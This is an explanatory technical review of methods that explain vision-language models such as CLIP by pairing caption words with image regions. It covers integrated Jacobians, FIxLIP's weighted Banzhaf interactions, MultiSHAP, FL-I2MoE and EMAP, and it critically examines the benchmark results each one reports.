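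Suppose a photograph and its caption score 0.30, the black image scores 0.15 with the caption, the photograph scores 0.12 with an empty caption, and the black image scores 0.10 with the empty caption. The pairs then add up to 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.13, and the other 0.17 doesn't appear in the table. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* criticises the method for leaving out such single-input effects. The omission matters less for matching words with regions, because the pairs still add up to the interaction.

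The 2023 version for sentences didn't need this assumption. Möller and colleagues shifted all vectors so that the baseline input had a vector of zero, stopped scaling them to length one, and fine-tuned the models to work with these changes. The best adjusted model had a rank correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with the benchmark's similarity ratings, compared with 87.6 for the unadjusted version. However, the method explains only the adjusted model, so it is of little use to someone who wants to understand the original. The 2025 survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* reports that approximate attributions for unmodified text encoders correlate sufficiently well with the exact ones, but this doesn't show how good the approximation is for CLIP.

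The other approximation in the CLIP study is to start the attribution from the second-last hidden layer of each encoder, because starting from the input can take a very large number of steps. In one of the 2023 sentence models, 50 steps gave an error of about 0.005 at layer 9, but similar precision took 1,000 steps at layer 7, and the error at earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500. In another model of the same depth, the error had begun to converge at every layer by 2,500 steps.

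By that layer, every position has taken in information from the rest of the picture. A high value at the mug's position means the vector there matched the word, but that vector may also carry information about the table or the bowl, and some information about the mug may have moved to other positions. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that hidden vectors are not strictly tied to the patch or word at their position, so the heat map is less precise than its sharp squares suggest.

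### Three simpler methods

Moeller and colleagues compared integrated Jacobians with three other ways to pair words and patches. The simplest is to pass each patch vector and each word vector through CLIP's final projection and multiply them. They tried this with vectors from the output layer and from the hidden layer that their own method uses.

*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) introduced Interaction-CAM, another gradient-based method, for models that compare two images. It gives more weight to features that both images activate and whose gradients are similar, and it produces one heat map per image. Moeller and colleagues used a version that scores pairs, and they showed that it equals their method with a single step at the real input and a baseline of zeros, which is the calculation that gave 18 instead of 9 for x².

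InteractionLIME, from 2023, doesn't use gradients. It hides random patches and words, records CLIP's score each time, and fits a simple formula to the scores:

score ≈ Σ W(r,t) × z_r × z_t + c,

where z is 1 for a visible patch or word and 0 for a hidden one. The fitted weight W(r,t) is the number for the pair.

The pointing test used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and boxes around objects. Each pair had a target object that the caption mentioned and that appeared only once in the picture. Moeller and colleagues scored the heat map for the object's word on pointing accuracy and measured the share of its positive attribution that fell inside the object's box. The table shows the results for OpenAI's original CLIP, along with results from image deletion and insertion tests that keep the caption complete.

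| Method | Pointing accuracy | Median share inside the box | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 72.3% | 16.3 | 24.4 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| Multiplication, hidden layer | 38.1% | 29.8% | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Multiplication, output layer | 21.4% | 18.1% | 24.0 | 16.2 |
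| Random order | – | – | 20.5 | 20.5 |

Integrated Jacobians beat the best alternative by 24 points in the pointing test, and by about as much in three other CLIP models fine-tuned on COCO. But the alternatives are weak. In the deletion and insertion tests, none of them clearly beats a random order, and multiplying the output vectors does much worse than random. Comparing integrated Jacobians with a random order is therefore more informative, and they reduce the area under the deletion curve by a fifth relative to that order.

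InteractionLIME may be better than these results suggest. Its code was not available, so Moeller and colleagues wrote their own version, which they found sensitive to its settings. They fitted it to 1,000 scores, although a picture of 196 patches with a ten-word caption has 1,960 weights to estimate. When they removed or restored words instead of patches, InteractionLIME did about as well as integrated Jacobians on OpenAI's CLIP and slightly better on a fine-tuned model. They suggest it works better on captions because there are far fewer words than patches.

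Sammani and colleagues rejected a pointing test for models that compare two images, because two images can match through a small part of an object. A box is a fairer target when a word names the whole object. But the comparison leaves out two useful controls: a map that always marks the centre of the image, and an ordinary heat map computed with only the object's name as the caption. If that heat map did as well as the table of pairs, the test would give no reason to prefer the table.

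The deletion and insertion tests can't settle this either, because keeping one input complete hides which word goes with which region.

The test that combines several photographs into one picture does measure the pairing of words with regions. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* reports higher scores on this test for integrated Jacobians than for its own method with two, three and four objects (0.88, 0.89 and 0.92, against at most 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86). With one object, integrated Jacobians scored lower (0.73 against 0.83). The test counts negative values outside the named object as correct, so a method can raise its score by finding mismatches as well as matches.

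### What the pairs show about CLIP

CLIP learns from whole captions and whole images, without boxes linking words to regions. Moeller and colleagues used the attributions to test whether it learns these links anyway. They took COCO photographs with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once, and compared each object's word with both boxes. A word's attribution was positive for its own object in 97.1% of cases and negative for the other object in 65.6%. Fine-tuning on COCO raised the second figure to 70.1%.

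They conclude that CLIP actively penalises mismatches, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for matching. If CLIP ignored the other object, the values would be small and about half of them would be negative. The actual share of negative values is only modestly higher, and the wrong object received a positive value in about a third of cases. It would help to know how often words get negative values for plain background.

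In another experiment, Moeller and colleagues kept the photograph fixed and replaced one object in the caption with a plausible alternative. For the café table, "a red mug beside a bowl" might become "a red vase beside a bowl". If CLIP links the word to the region, the attribution between the mug's box and the word should fall when "vase" replaces "mug". They used about 100 COCO captions they altered by hand, and captions from HNC (Hard Negative Captions), which a program builds from a template.

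In the COCO pairs, the replacement lowered the overall score in 95.2% of cases and the attribution to the region also in 95.2%. (The reported sample size is 100 pairs, which can't produce this percentage, so the number counted must have been slightly different.) In the HNC pairs, the score fell in 89.1% of cases but the attribution to the region in only 74.1%. In at least 15% of HNC pairs, the score fell even though the attribution to the object's region did not. The drop in those pairs must have come from other words, other patches or the effects that the table leaves out.

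This is direct evidence that changing one word changes what a region contributes to CLIP's score. But the new caption also changes the target, as in every CLIP experiment.

### Sheep, snowboards and baseball fields

The links between words and image regions vary greatly with the kind of object. In a CLIP model trained on LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, an average of 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the box around the sheep, compared with 7% for "snowboard". Bears and elephants also ranked near the top, while mobile phones and baseball bats ranked near the bottom.

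Object size probably explains part of this range. A map that spread its values evenly over the picture would score 0.5 for an object whose box fills half the picture and 0.02 for one whose box fills a fiftieth. Phones, bats and snowboards tend to be small or thin, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP represents the word less well.

Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison because the boxes and the explanation method stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the model itself. Five rounds of ordinary CLIP training on COCO captions, without boxes, raised the LAION model's pointing accuracy from 63.3% to 83.2% and OpenAI's from 79.0% to 82.9%. Horses, benches, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks improved most. In one photograph, the original LAION model gave the surfboard a negative value for the word "surfboard", while the fine-tuned model identified it clearly. Moeller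 and colleagues take these gains as a sign that even very large training sets leave gaps for particular objects.

For each of three models, they also sorted by hand the roughly 200 worst cases, where less than a fifth of the positive attribution fell inside the box. About half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. The rest included partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, real misidentifications, and maps that extended slightly beyond the box.

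A low score in a baseball scene is hard to interpret. CLIP may recognise "baseball bat" from the players and the field, in which case a map that marks them correctly shows that CLIP is using a shortcut. Or information about the bat may have moved to other positions before the second-last layer, in which case the map marks those positions. Covering the bat in the original photograph and measuring the score again would help to distinguish these explanations. If the score hardly fell, the shortcut would be more likely.

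### Where people look when they hear "eat"

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, August 2026) applied the method to a word that doesn't name the region. It tested whether CLIP's attributions show the same pattern that Altmann and Kamide found in people's gaze in 1999. In their experiment, people saw a scene with a boy, a cake and some toys while they listened to a sentence. After "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before hearing it mentioned. After "The boy will move", they also looked at the toys.

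They used the original 18 pictures, each with two sentences that differed only in the verb. One verb fitted only one object in the scene, the target, as "eat" fits the cake. The other verb fitted all four objects. For each sentence, they computed the table of word-patch pairs and added up the values for the words from the start of the sentence to each point in it. They set negative values to zero, rescaled the map to add up to 1, and totalled the values around each object. They measured preference as the target's total minus the average total for the other objects.

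Across four CLIP models, the restrictive verb raised the preference for the target by 0.267 at the verb and the following "the" (p < 0.001). Once the sentence named the object, the difference fell to 0.033 and was not significant. This decrease was significant across the models (p = 0.005), but in only one of the four when analysed separately. A comparison using only CLIP's text encoder, with written labels instead of the picture, showed a weaker trend in the same direction (p = 0.081).

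These attributions reproduce the direction of the human pattern, but the researchers did not fit them to recorded eye movements or compare the two picture by picture, so the title's claim that CLIP predicts gaze preferences is broader than the test. The result also depends on choices in the analysis. No model showed an effect without rescaling, and setting negative values to zero worked best of the four options they tried. They excluded a fifth model because it gave the target a negative value as soon as the verb appeared. They call this a technical artefact, but it also contradicts the hypothesis.

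They discard negative values on the grounds that such values are generally unreliable. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that negative values show CLIP penalising mismatched objects.

The word "cake" could also have influenced the result before its own attributions were added. Shankar and colleagues fed CLIP the complete sentence and stopped adding up the attributions after "eat". They argue that this is safe because a word's vector in CLIP doesn't depend on later words. But CLIP takes the vector for the whole text from a marker after the last word, and "cake" can change how "eat" influences that marker. Both sentences end in the same noun, so the noun alone wouldn't favour "eat" over "move", but it might strengthen the effect of a verb that fits it. Running the model on just "The boy will eat" would rule this out.

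CLIP may simply have learned that captions with "eat" go with pictures of food, so even a clear result wouldn't show that it predicts the rest of the sentence. Shankar and colleagues accept this and note that the human experiment has the same ambiguity. They suggest showing two edible objects, one much more strongly associated with "eat", or changing who does the eating while keeping the verb.

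## Pairing words with regions by removing both

Integrated Jacobians pair words with patches by following CLIP's gradients. In practice, this limits them to models with separate encoders, and it leaves out what a word or patch contributes alone. Removing words and patches avoids both limits. A program can hide a word and a patch together, then each alone, and compute their interaction from the model's outputs without any gradients. But the result depends on what else is visible, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

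### Words and patches as players

Game theorists faced the same problem when they tried to divide a joint payoff among players who do better in some groups than in others. Here the players are the n words and patches. The payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the set S is visible, with a baseline input in place of the rest. For a patch r and a word t, the four-term difference in the context S is

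Δ(S) = v(S + r + t) − v(S + r) − v(S + t) + v(S).

Removing a word from the full prompt measures this only in the context where every other input is visible. An interaction index averages Δ(S) over all sets S that contain neither r nor t.

The Shapley interaction index gives each context S the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. This is equivalent to picking the number of visible inputs uniformly from 0 to n − 2, then picking a random set of that size. In the Banzhaf index, each of the other inputs is kept independently with probability 1/2. The weighted Banzhaf index replaces 1/2 with a probability p, so a context has the weight p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − 2 − |S|).

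With many inputs, these choices produce very different contexts. For a picture of 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens, fair coin flips nearly always leave between 90 and 134 of the 224 inputs outside the pair visible. With p = 0.7, the range is about 136 to 177. Under the Shapley index, about one context in ten leaves a tenth of these inputs or fewer visible.

The choice of p also affects what the index can detect. In the earlier example where the model needs both words of "a red mug", "mug" interacts with the patch only when "red" is visible, so the weighted Banzhaf index is p. In the example where either word of "a mug, a cup" is enough, "mug" interacts with the patch only when "cup" is hidden, so the index is 1 − p.

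With fair coins, the index is 0.5 in both cases. With p = 0.7, it is 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so it detects both dependences and distinguishes them. However, the values for the two words no longer sum to the drop in output from removing the patch, which is 1 in both cases. They sum to 1.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

### FIxLIP: fitting a formula to masked inputs

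Averaging over contexts separately for every pair would take an enormous number of model runs. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, estimates all the pairs from one set of runs. Its method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words from CLIP, records the score each time, and fits the formula

v̂(S) = e₀ + (sum of e_i over visible inputs) + (sum of e_ij over visible pairs).

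The constant e₀ estimates the score with everything hidden. Each e_i is the effect of one word or patch by itself, and each e_ij is what two inputs add when both are visible. The pairs include two words or two patches as well as a word and a patch. The fit chooses the numbers that minimise

Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − |S|) × (v(S) − v̂(S))².

This is the squared error averaged over masks that keep each input with probability p, and the resulting e_ij are weighted Banzhaf interactions. A hidden patch is filled with the average colour of CLIP's training images. The text encoder ignores a hidden word but leaves its place empty, so the other words keep their positions.

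Heavy masking gives misleading results because CLIP wasn't trained on such inputs. With a low p, "a red mug beside a bowl of lemons" might shrink to "a beside of". CLIP still returns a score, and the fit has to match that score, so the resulting numbers reflect CLIP's behaviour on fragments more than on the original photograph and caption.

The experiments support a higher p, though not for every purpose. When the program deleted inputs step by step, the explanation fitted with p = 0.7 was more accurate over the first half of the deletions, and the one fitted with p = 0.3 was more accurate over the second half. Each also predicted CLIP's scores best on masks like those used to fit it. But the p = 0.7 fit did much better on heavily masked inputs than the p = 0.3 fit did on lightly masked ones, so 0.7 is the safer default. For each CLIP model, the test used only the 1,000 COCO pairs with the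 highest scores, so the results may not hold for lower-scoring pairs.

### From pairs back to a heat map

A FIxLIP explanation also contains a heat map. The value of input i is

e_i + p × (sum of e_ij over all partners j).

Adding input i to a set raises the formula's value by e_i, plus e_ij for every partner j that is already visible. Each partner is visible with probability p. If p were 1, the increase would equal the drop from removing input i from the complete picture and caption, and if p were 0, it would equal the gain from showing input i alone.

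The toy models with two patches and two words show what the conversion loses. Each model is already a sum of single and pairwise terms, so the fit is exact.

| Model | Single terms | Pairwise terms | Value of every input at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: a·c + b·d | 0 | Mug patch with "mug": 1; lemon patch with "lemons": 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Y: a·d + b·c | 0 | Mug patch with "lemons": 1; lemon patch with "mug": 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
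| Z: a + b + c + d − 2 | 1 each | None | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |

Removing inputs one at a time from the full picture and caption gave all three models the same maps. Averaging each input's effect over contexts distinguishes the additive model Z from X and Y, because an input in X or Y contributes nothing when its partner is hidden. X and Y still look identical, because the conversion sums over each input's partners, which loses track of which ones they were.

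In a photograph of an elephant with a small white bird, FIxLIP links the word "elephant" to the patches that show the elephant, and the words "white" and "bird" to the one patch that contains the bird. But the word "bird" has a negative value of its own, because removing it might raise the score. The pairs show that CLIP matched the word to the right patch, though a reader who saw only the negative value might conclude that CLIP had failed to find the bird.

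### 25,425 pairs

An image split into 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens give 226 inputs, which form 25,425 pairs. Only 5,880 of these pairs join a text token to a patch. Two text tokens make up 435 pairs, and two patches make up 19,110, about three quarters of the total.

Estimating so many numbers takes many scores, but CLIP can compute them quickly because it encodes images and text separately. Encoding m masked images and m masked captions takes 2m encoder runs, and comparing every image with every caption gives m² scores. For example, 1,000 of each give a million scores. This works because the coin flips for the patches are independent of those for the words. It is unknown whether the sampling for Shapley weights can be split in this way. In the experiments, the Banzhaf version used about 2.1 million scores per explanation and the Shapley version used about 131,000, with similar running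 times.

A million scores obtained this way contain less information than a million independent ones, because each masked image appears in a thousand of them. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* proves limits on how much information is lost. With m = 1,000, the estimate of the fit's error is at best as precise as one from a million independent scores, and at worst about as precise as one from 500. Where a model falls in this range depends on how much the error varies between masked images and between masked captions.

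For pictures of 196 patches, FIxLIP also fits fewer pairs. It can keep the 72 inputs with the largest heat-map values and fit only the 2,556 pairs among them. This can discard an input that matters, such as a patch that does nothing alone but raises the score with one word and lowers it equally with another, because its heat-map value is zero. Alternatively, FIxLIP can fit only pairs of a word and a patch, which leaves out interactions within the picture and within the caption. Accuracy still falls as the number of inputs grows.

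### Four photographs in one picture

Pairwise methods have their clearest advantage in the test on pictures made of four photographs. The caption names between one and four of the objects. For each object's word, positive values on its own photograph and negative values on the other three count as correct, and the score is the correct share of the total weight. The table shows results for a CLIP model with 49 patches. The methods that score single inputs include Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heat map designed for CLIP.

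| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values for single inputs | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, all versions | 0.78–0.83 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The paper concludes that single-input methods fail a basic check, but using one map for the whole caption makes that failure almost inevitable. If the map has no negative values and is applied equally to all four words, it scores exactly 0.25, the chance level, wherever its values fall, because each photograph is right for one word and wrong for the other three. The highest possible score is 0.5 with two named objects and 0.33 with three.

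Grad-ECLIP's scores stay close to these limits, though its 0.28 is slightly above the last one, perhaps because it also scores the words. When the caption names one object, the test requires only one map, and Grad-ECLIP scores 0.68 and integrated Jacobians 0.73. The fall from 0.68 to 0.28 therefore comes mostly from using one map for several words.

The chance level also differs between methods. A table of random numbers with as many negative values as positive ones would score about 0.5, since half the weight in every photograph would have the correct sign. FIxLIP and integrated Jacobians both use negative values, so 0.5 is the better reference for them. Both still score well above 0.5, which is good evidence that CLIP links each name to the right photograph. Integrated Jacobians may do better with several objects because they estimate only the interactions between words and patches, which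 are what this test measures.

### Deleting words as well as patches

Integrated Jacobians lose their advantage in the paper's deletion and insertion tests, which remove words and patches together. For each number k, the program uses the explanation to choose the k inputs that should give the highest score and the k that should give the lowest. It runs CLIP on both sets, and the area between the two resulting curves measures the explanation's quality. With a heat map, the best set is the k inputs with the highest values, but with pairs the program has to search for it, because the best set of eight inputs may not contain the best set of seven.

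FIxLIP did best on this test and even found words and patches whose removal raised CLIP's score above the original. Integrated Jacobians did poorly, although they had clearly beaten a random order in the tests by Moeller and colleagues. Those tests removed patches but kept the caption complete.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* attributes this to the derivative method's omission of the effects of single inputs and the interactions between two words or two patches. Suppose a model's score is the product of the mug patch and the word "mug", plus 3 if the word "photo" is present, whatever the picture shows. A table of word-patch interactions would have a 1 for the mug and zeros for everything that involves "photo", so it would rank "photo" last, although removing "photo" lowers the score three times as much as removing "mug". A test that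 keeps the caption complete can't detect this error because "photo" then adds 3 at every step.

Interactions between two patches matter when the patches contain the same information. If two patches show the same mug and either is enough on its own, a word-patch table lists both as useful. A negative interaction term between the patches would show that the second adds little once the first is visible.

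This diagnosis is plausible, but the paper presents it as an opinion. Refitting FIxLIP without the single-input and within-modality terms would test it. If the diagnosis is right, FIxLIP's curves should fall towards those of the derivative method. For now, the two sets of results suggest using integrated Jacobians to match words with regions, and FIxLIP to predict how CLIP's score changes when parts of the input are removed.

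### MultiSHAP and models that mix words with patches

*MultiSHAP* applies removal to models in which words and patches pass through the same layers, without using gradients or separate encoders. It replaces hidden patches with zeros and hidden words with a mask token, draws K random contexts, and averages the four-term difference over them for each word-patch pair. The tests covered CLIP and two models that mix words with patches: ViLT, which answers questions about photographs, and GestaltMML, which diagnoses genetic syndromes from faces.

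Despite its name, the algorithm as printed may not compute Shapley interactions. It picks each context uniformly from all possible sets, which is the fair-coin sampling used for the Banzhaf index. The paper also mentions sampling by the number of visible inputs, which could restore the Shapley weights.

In one example, ViLT correctly answers "no" to "Are both dogs white?" about a picture of a white dog and a brown one. The word "white" has negative interactions with the white dog. The paper describes this as suppression that filters out misleading evidence. A simpler reading is that the white dog is evidence against the answer "no", so an accurate explanation should give it a negative value.

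The examples of mistakes are harder to interpret. When asked for the colour of a bottle top in a fridge, ViLT answers "orange" instead of "white", and the map shows strong positive interactions with colourful objects lower down. The paper concludes that these objects led the model to the wrong answer. This follows only if the map explains the score for "orange", but the paper describes the score as that of the predicted answer in one place and that of the correct answer in another. If the map explains the score for "white", the same positive values mean that the colourful objects supported the right answer.

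MultiSHAP also summarises each table of pairs by the positive share of its weight. This share averages 0.52 for both question-answering models, and 0.56 and 0.54 for CLIP on two sets of captioned photographs. Random noise centred on zero would give 0.50, so the averages provide little evidence about how these models combine their inputs. The paper reports no deletion test to show whether the individual pairs are right.

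In principle, MultiSHAP works on closed models, because it only needs to submit masked inputs and read a score. But every experiment used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. A commercial interface would have to return the probability of a chosen answer, and the mask token would need a substitute. AnswerMap obtained first-token probabilities from a closed OpenAI model, but it made at most 58 calls in the example reported. Pairwise methods need thousands.

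For ViLT, a small model with 49 patches, MultiSHAP took 17.5 seconds per question on a laptop with 32 contexts and 70 seconds with 128. The number of runs is proportional to contexts × patches × words, so LLaVA-1.5, with 576 image tokens and a ten-word question, would need about 184,000 runs for 32 contexts, or about five hours at ten runs per second. Grouping the tokens into 64 regions would reduce this to about 20,000 runs and 34 minutes. FIxLIP's shortcut doesn't help here because a decoder model has to process every combination of masked image and masked question separately.

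### FL-I2MoE: separating redundancy from conflict

A negative interaction can mean that two inputs repeat each other or that they conflict. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* tries to separate the two cases with FL-I2MoE, a layer that the researchers train on top of frozen encoders. The method therefore explains the new model they have built and can't be applied to a finished one. The layer contains several small networks, or experts: one for what only the image provides, one for what only the text provides, one for synergy and one for redundancy. Another network sets the weight of each expert's answer.

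*Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes how the experts learn their roles. Training replaces either the image or the text with random noise. It rewards the redundancy expert for giving a stable output when one is missing, and the synergy expert for responding when the combination is disrupted.

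After training, the program scores pairs of features, which are the encoders' vectors for patches and words. It averages the four-term difference over random contexts to measure synergy, and it uses a separate formula for redundancy. Let g_u and g_v be the gains from adding each feature alone, g_uv the gain from adding both, and g_max the larger of g_u and g_v. Then

redundancy = mean of max(0, min(g_uv, g_max)) / (1 + mean of |g_uv − g_max|).

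The score is high when the better feature helps a lot on its own and adding the other one makes little difference. Three invented pairs, each in a single context, illustrate this.

| Case | Gain from u | Gain from v | Gain from both | Four-term difference | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.80 |
| v undermines u | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.13 |
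| v does nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |

The formula separates redundancy from conflict, as intended. But it gives the same high score to a pair in which one feature does nothing, because its numerator uses only the larger of the two gains. The program considers only features that a gradient method ranks highly, which makes idle ones less likely. Using the smaller gain instead would address the problem directly.

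The masking results are also weak. For film genres, the researchers took the top 10% of features from the poster and the plot summary and masked 5% of the pairs between them. Masking random pairs lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.679 to 0.570, and masking the pairs with the most synergy lowered it to 0.560. The difference was slightly larger when they chose pairs by redundancy, with a score of 0.593 against 0.614 for random pairs. For hate speech in tweets with pictures, accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.680 whether they masked the pairs with the most synergy or random ones. Most of the drop therefore came from masking important features, regardless of how the program paired them. The paper claims a consistent advantage across its three datasets, but choosing pairs by synergy had no advantage on the tweets.

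The experts' assigned roles also don't reliably describe what they do. Kim and colleagues tested FL-I2MoE on artificial data in which the answer depends entirely on combining the two inputs. The synergy expert received only 16% of the weight, less than the 25% it would get if all four experts counted equally. Penalizing similar internal vectors during training raised its share to 27%.

They also tested explanations on ENRICO, a dataset that pairs app screenshots with wireframe drawings instead of text. Masking the features an explanation ranked highest lowered the prediction's score by 13.2 points more than masking random ones. The margin was 16.5 points without training for roles and 29.1 with both the roles and the penalty, although the 29.1 varied a lot between the three training runs. An output from the "synergy expert" therefore doesn't show that the model combined its inputs, and the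 interaction still has to be measured.

### Red cubes and blue spheres

All these methods stop at pairs, but some meanings need three inputs. For a model to match "red cube" correctly, the patch showing the cube should count in favour of "red" only if "red" describes the cube. The smallest example is a score that is 1 when the patch, "red" and "cube" are all visible and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, the best formula with single and pairwise terms has a constant of 0.125, a value of −0.25 for each input and a value of 0.5 for each pair. It predicts 0.875 when all three inputs are visible and 0.125 when only two are.

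This formula accounts for 86% of the variation in the score, but it assigns "red" and the patch an interaction of 0.5 even though they have no effect on the score without "cube". A pairwise explanation can therefore fit well overall and still miss how the model connects an adjective to its noun. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* reports a possible three-way interaction in CLIP, where two neighbouring patches show parts of the word "town" on a sign and interact strongly with each other and with "town" in the caption.

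CLIP itself often fails to make such connections. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of two objects, each with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time for simple shapes and 50% and 51% of the time for two sets of more realistic scenes, compared with 50% for guessing.

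However, each encoder's vector does contain the information. A linear classifier could identify a given object's attribute with 95–99% accuracy from the image vector and 99–100% from the text vector, even for combinations it had not seen in training. CLIP loses the connection between object and attribute when it compares the two vectors. Multiplying the text vectors by a learned matrix recovered part of it on several benchmarks, without changing the encoders.

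This helps explain why pairwise explanations suit CLIP. If CLIP mostly matches a caption as a collection of separate words, an explanation that can't represent "red" modifying "cube" misses little. In a decoder model that reliably distinguishes the two captions, "cube" has to affect which region "red" matches, so FIxLIP may not be as accurate there as it is on CLIP. Spatial relations are even harder to explain with pairs, because "the mug is to the left of the bowl" involves two regions and several words.

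Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that training can't fully solve the problem for CLIP. They prove, for an idealised world of objects and attributes, that no set of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can represent both basic descriptions and which attribute belongs to which object. They prove the same for spatial relations and for negation. The proof rules out only a perfect arrangement of vectors, so it is compatible with the partial improvement that Koishigarina and colleagues found.

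Kang and colleagues instead propose keeping the similarity between every word and every patch and training a small network to compute the score from that table. Such a network can detect that "red" and "cube" match the same patch, which is a three-way combination. An explanation could include the same combinations without becoming too large. There are about 1.9 million triples among 226 inputs, but a ten-word caption and 196 patches give only 8,820 triples of two words and one patch, about a third of the number of pairs among the 226 inputs.

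## The third view: much of the answer comes from the text alone

A map that highlights a banana explains little about why a model answered "yellow" if the model would have given the same answer without the photograph. Supporters of the third view therefore want to measure whether a model combines image and text before trying to explain how. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a model can be accurate without combining them.

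*Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the evidence for this view. Its opening figure shows a question-answering model that still picks the right option when the picture is completely black. The figure is an illustration rather than an experimental result, but the survey also describes experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, models had to navigate by following written instructions, and their performance dropped sharply when words were hidden but not when every image token was hidden.

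### Where language priors come from

Some answers are very common in the training data. Sim and colleagues describe models that answered "two" to 51% of counting questions. If "two" is also the most common correct answer in the test, such a model will often be right without counting. Other early models relied mostly on the first few words of the question.

The wording of test questions can also reveal the answer. *MMGist* (2026) separates questions whose phrasing or options leave only one plausible answer from questions that need only general knowledge. Given only the text, models correctly answered 66.7% of the questions on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Both benchmarks are largely multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

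### EMAP: removing the interaction from a model's predictions

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed a way to test whether a model's accuracy depends on combining its inputs. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), pairs every image in a test set with every text, including pairs that don't belong together, and records the model's score for each. It then replaces the score of each real pair with

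EMAP(I,T) = average of f over all images with text T + average of f over all texts with image I − average of f over all pairs.

The first term depends only on the text and the second only on the image, so the result is an additive model. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model comes closer to the original scores in squared error. If accuracy falls when this model's scores replace the original ones, the interaction between text and image was helping, and if accuracy stays the same, the original model could have done as well without that interaction.

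Suppose photograph A shows a red mug and a blue napkin, and photograph B shows a blue mug and a red napkin. One question asks for the mug's colour, and the other asks for the napkin's. The score is the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue", so a positive score means the model answers "red". Model P uses both the photograph and the question. Model Q ignores the photograph and always answers "red" for the mug and "blue" for the napkin.

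| Photograph, question | Correct answer | P: score | P: EMAP | Q: score | Q: EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mug | red | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| A, napkin | blue | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| B, mug | blue | −2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| B, napkin | red | +2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

For model P and the mug question, the average over the two photographs is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The average over the two questions for photograph A and the overall average are also 0, so EMAP gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and P falls from four correct answers to guessing. For model Q, the average for the mug question is 2 and the other two averages are 0, so EMAP returns the original score of 2. Q is right only about photograph A. But in a test set where nearly all mugs were red and nearly all napkins blue, Q would be nearly perfect, and EMAP would show that it achieved that accuracy without any interaction.

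The part that EMAP removes, f(I,T) − EMAP(I,T), is the four-term difference averaged over baselines taken from every other image and text in the test set. Using real inputs as baselines avoids grey pictures and padding tokens, but it means running the model on mismatched pairs, such as a question about a mug with a photograph of a dog. It also takes N² runs for N test pairs, or 250,000 runs for 500 pairs. For larger test sets, Hessel and Lee average the results from random samples of 500 pairs.

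### Social media posts and visual questions

Hessel and Lee tested EMAP on seven tasks that classify or rank social media posts that include pictures, and on two question-answering benchmarks designed to require both the question and the picture. For the social media tasks, they also trained a linear model, which is additive by design. The rows use different measures (accuracy, area under the curve or F1), so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

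| Task | Linear model | Best model with interactions | Same model after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: the author's intent | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: how the meanings of image and text relate | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: how closely image and text overlap | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: whether the image adds meaning or shows the text | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which post is more popular | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
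| Twitter: sentiment, about 600 posts | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 4,000 posts | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Visual questions: VQA 2.0 | – | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| Visual questions: GQA | – | 60.3 | 41.0 |

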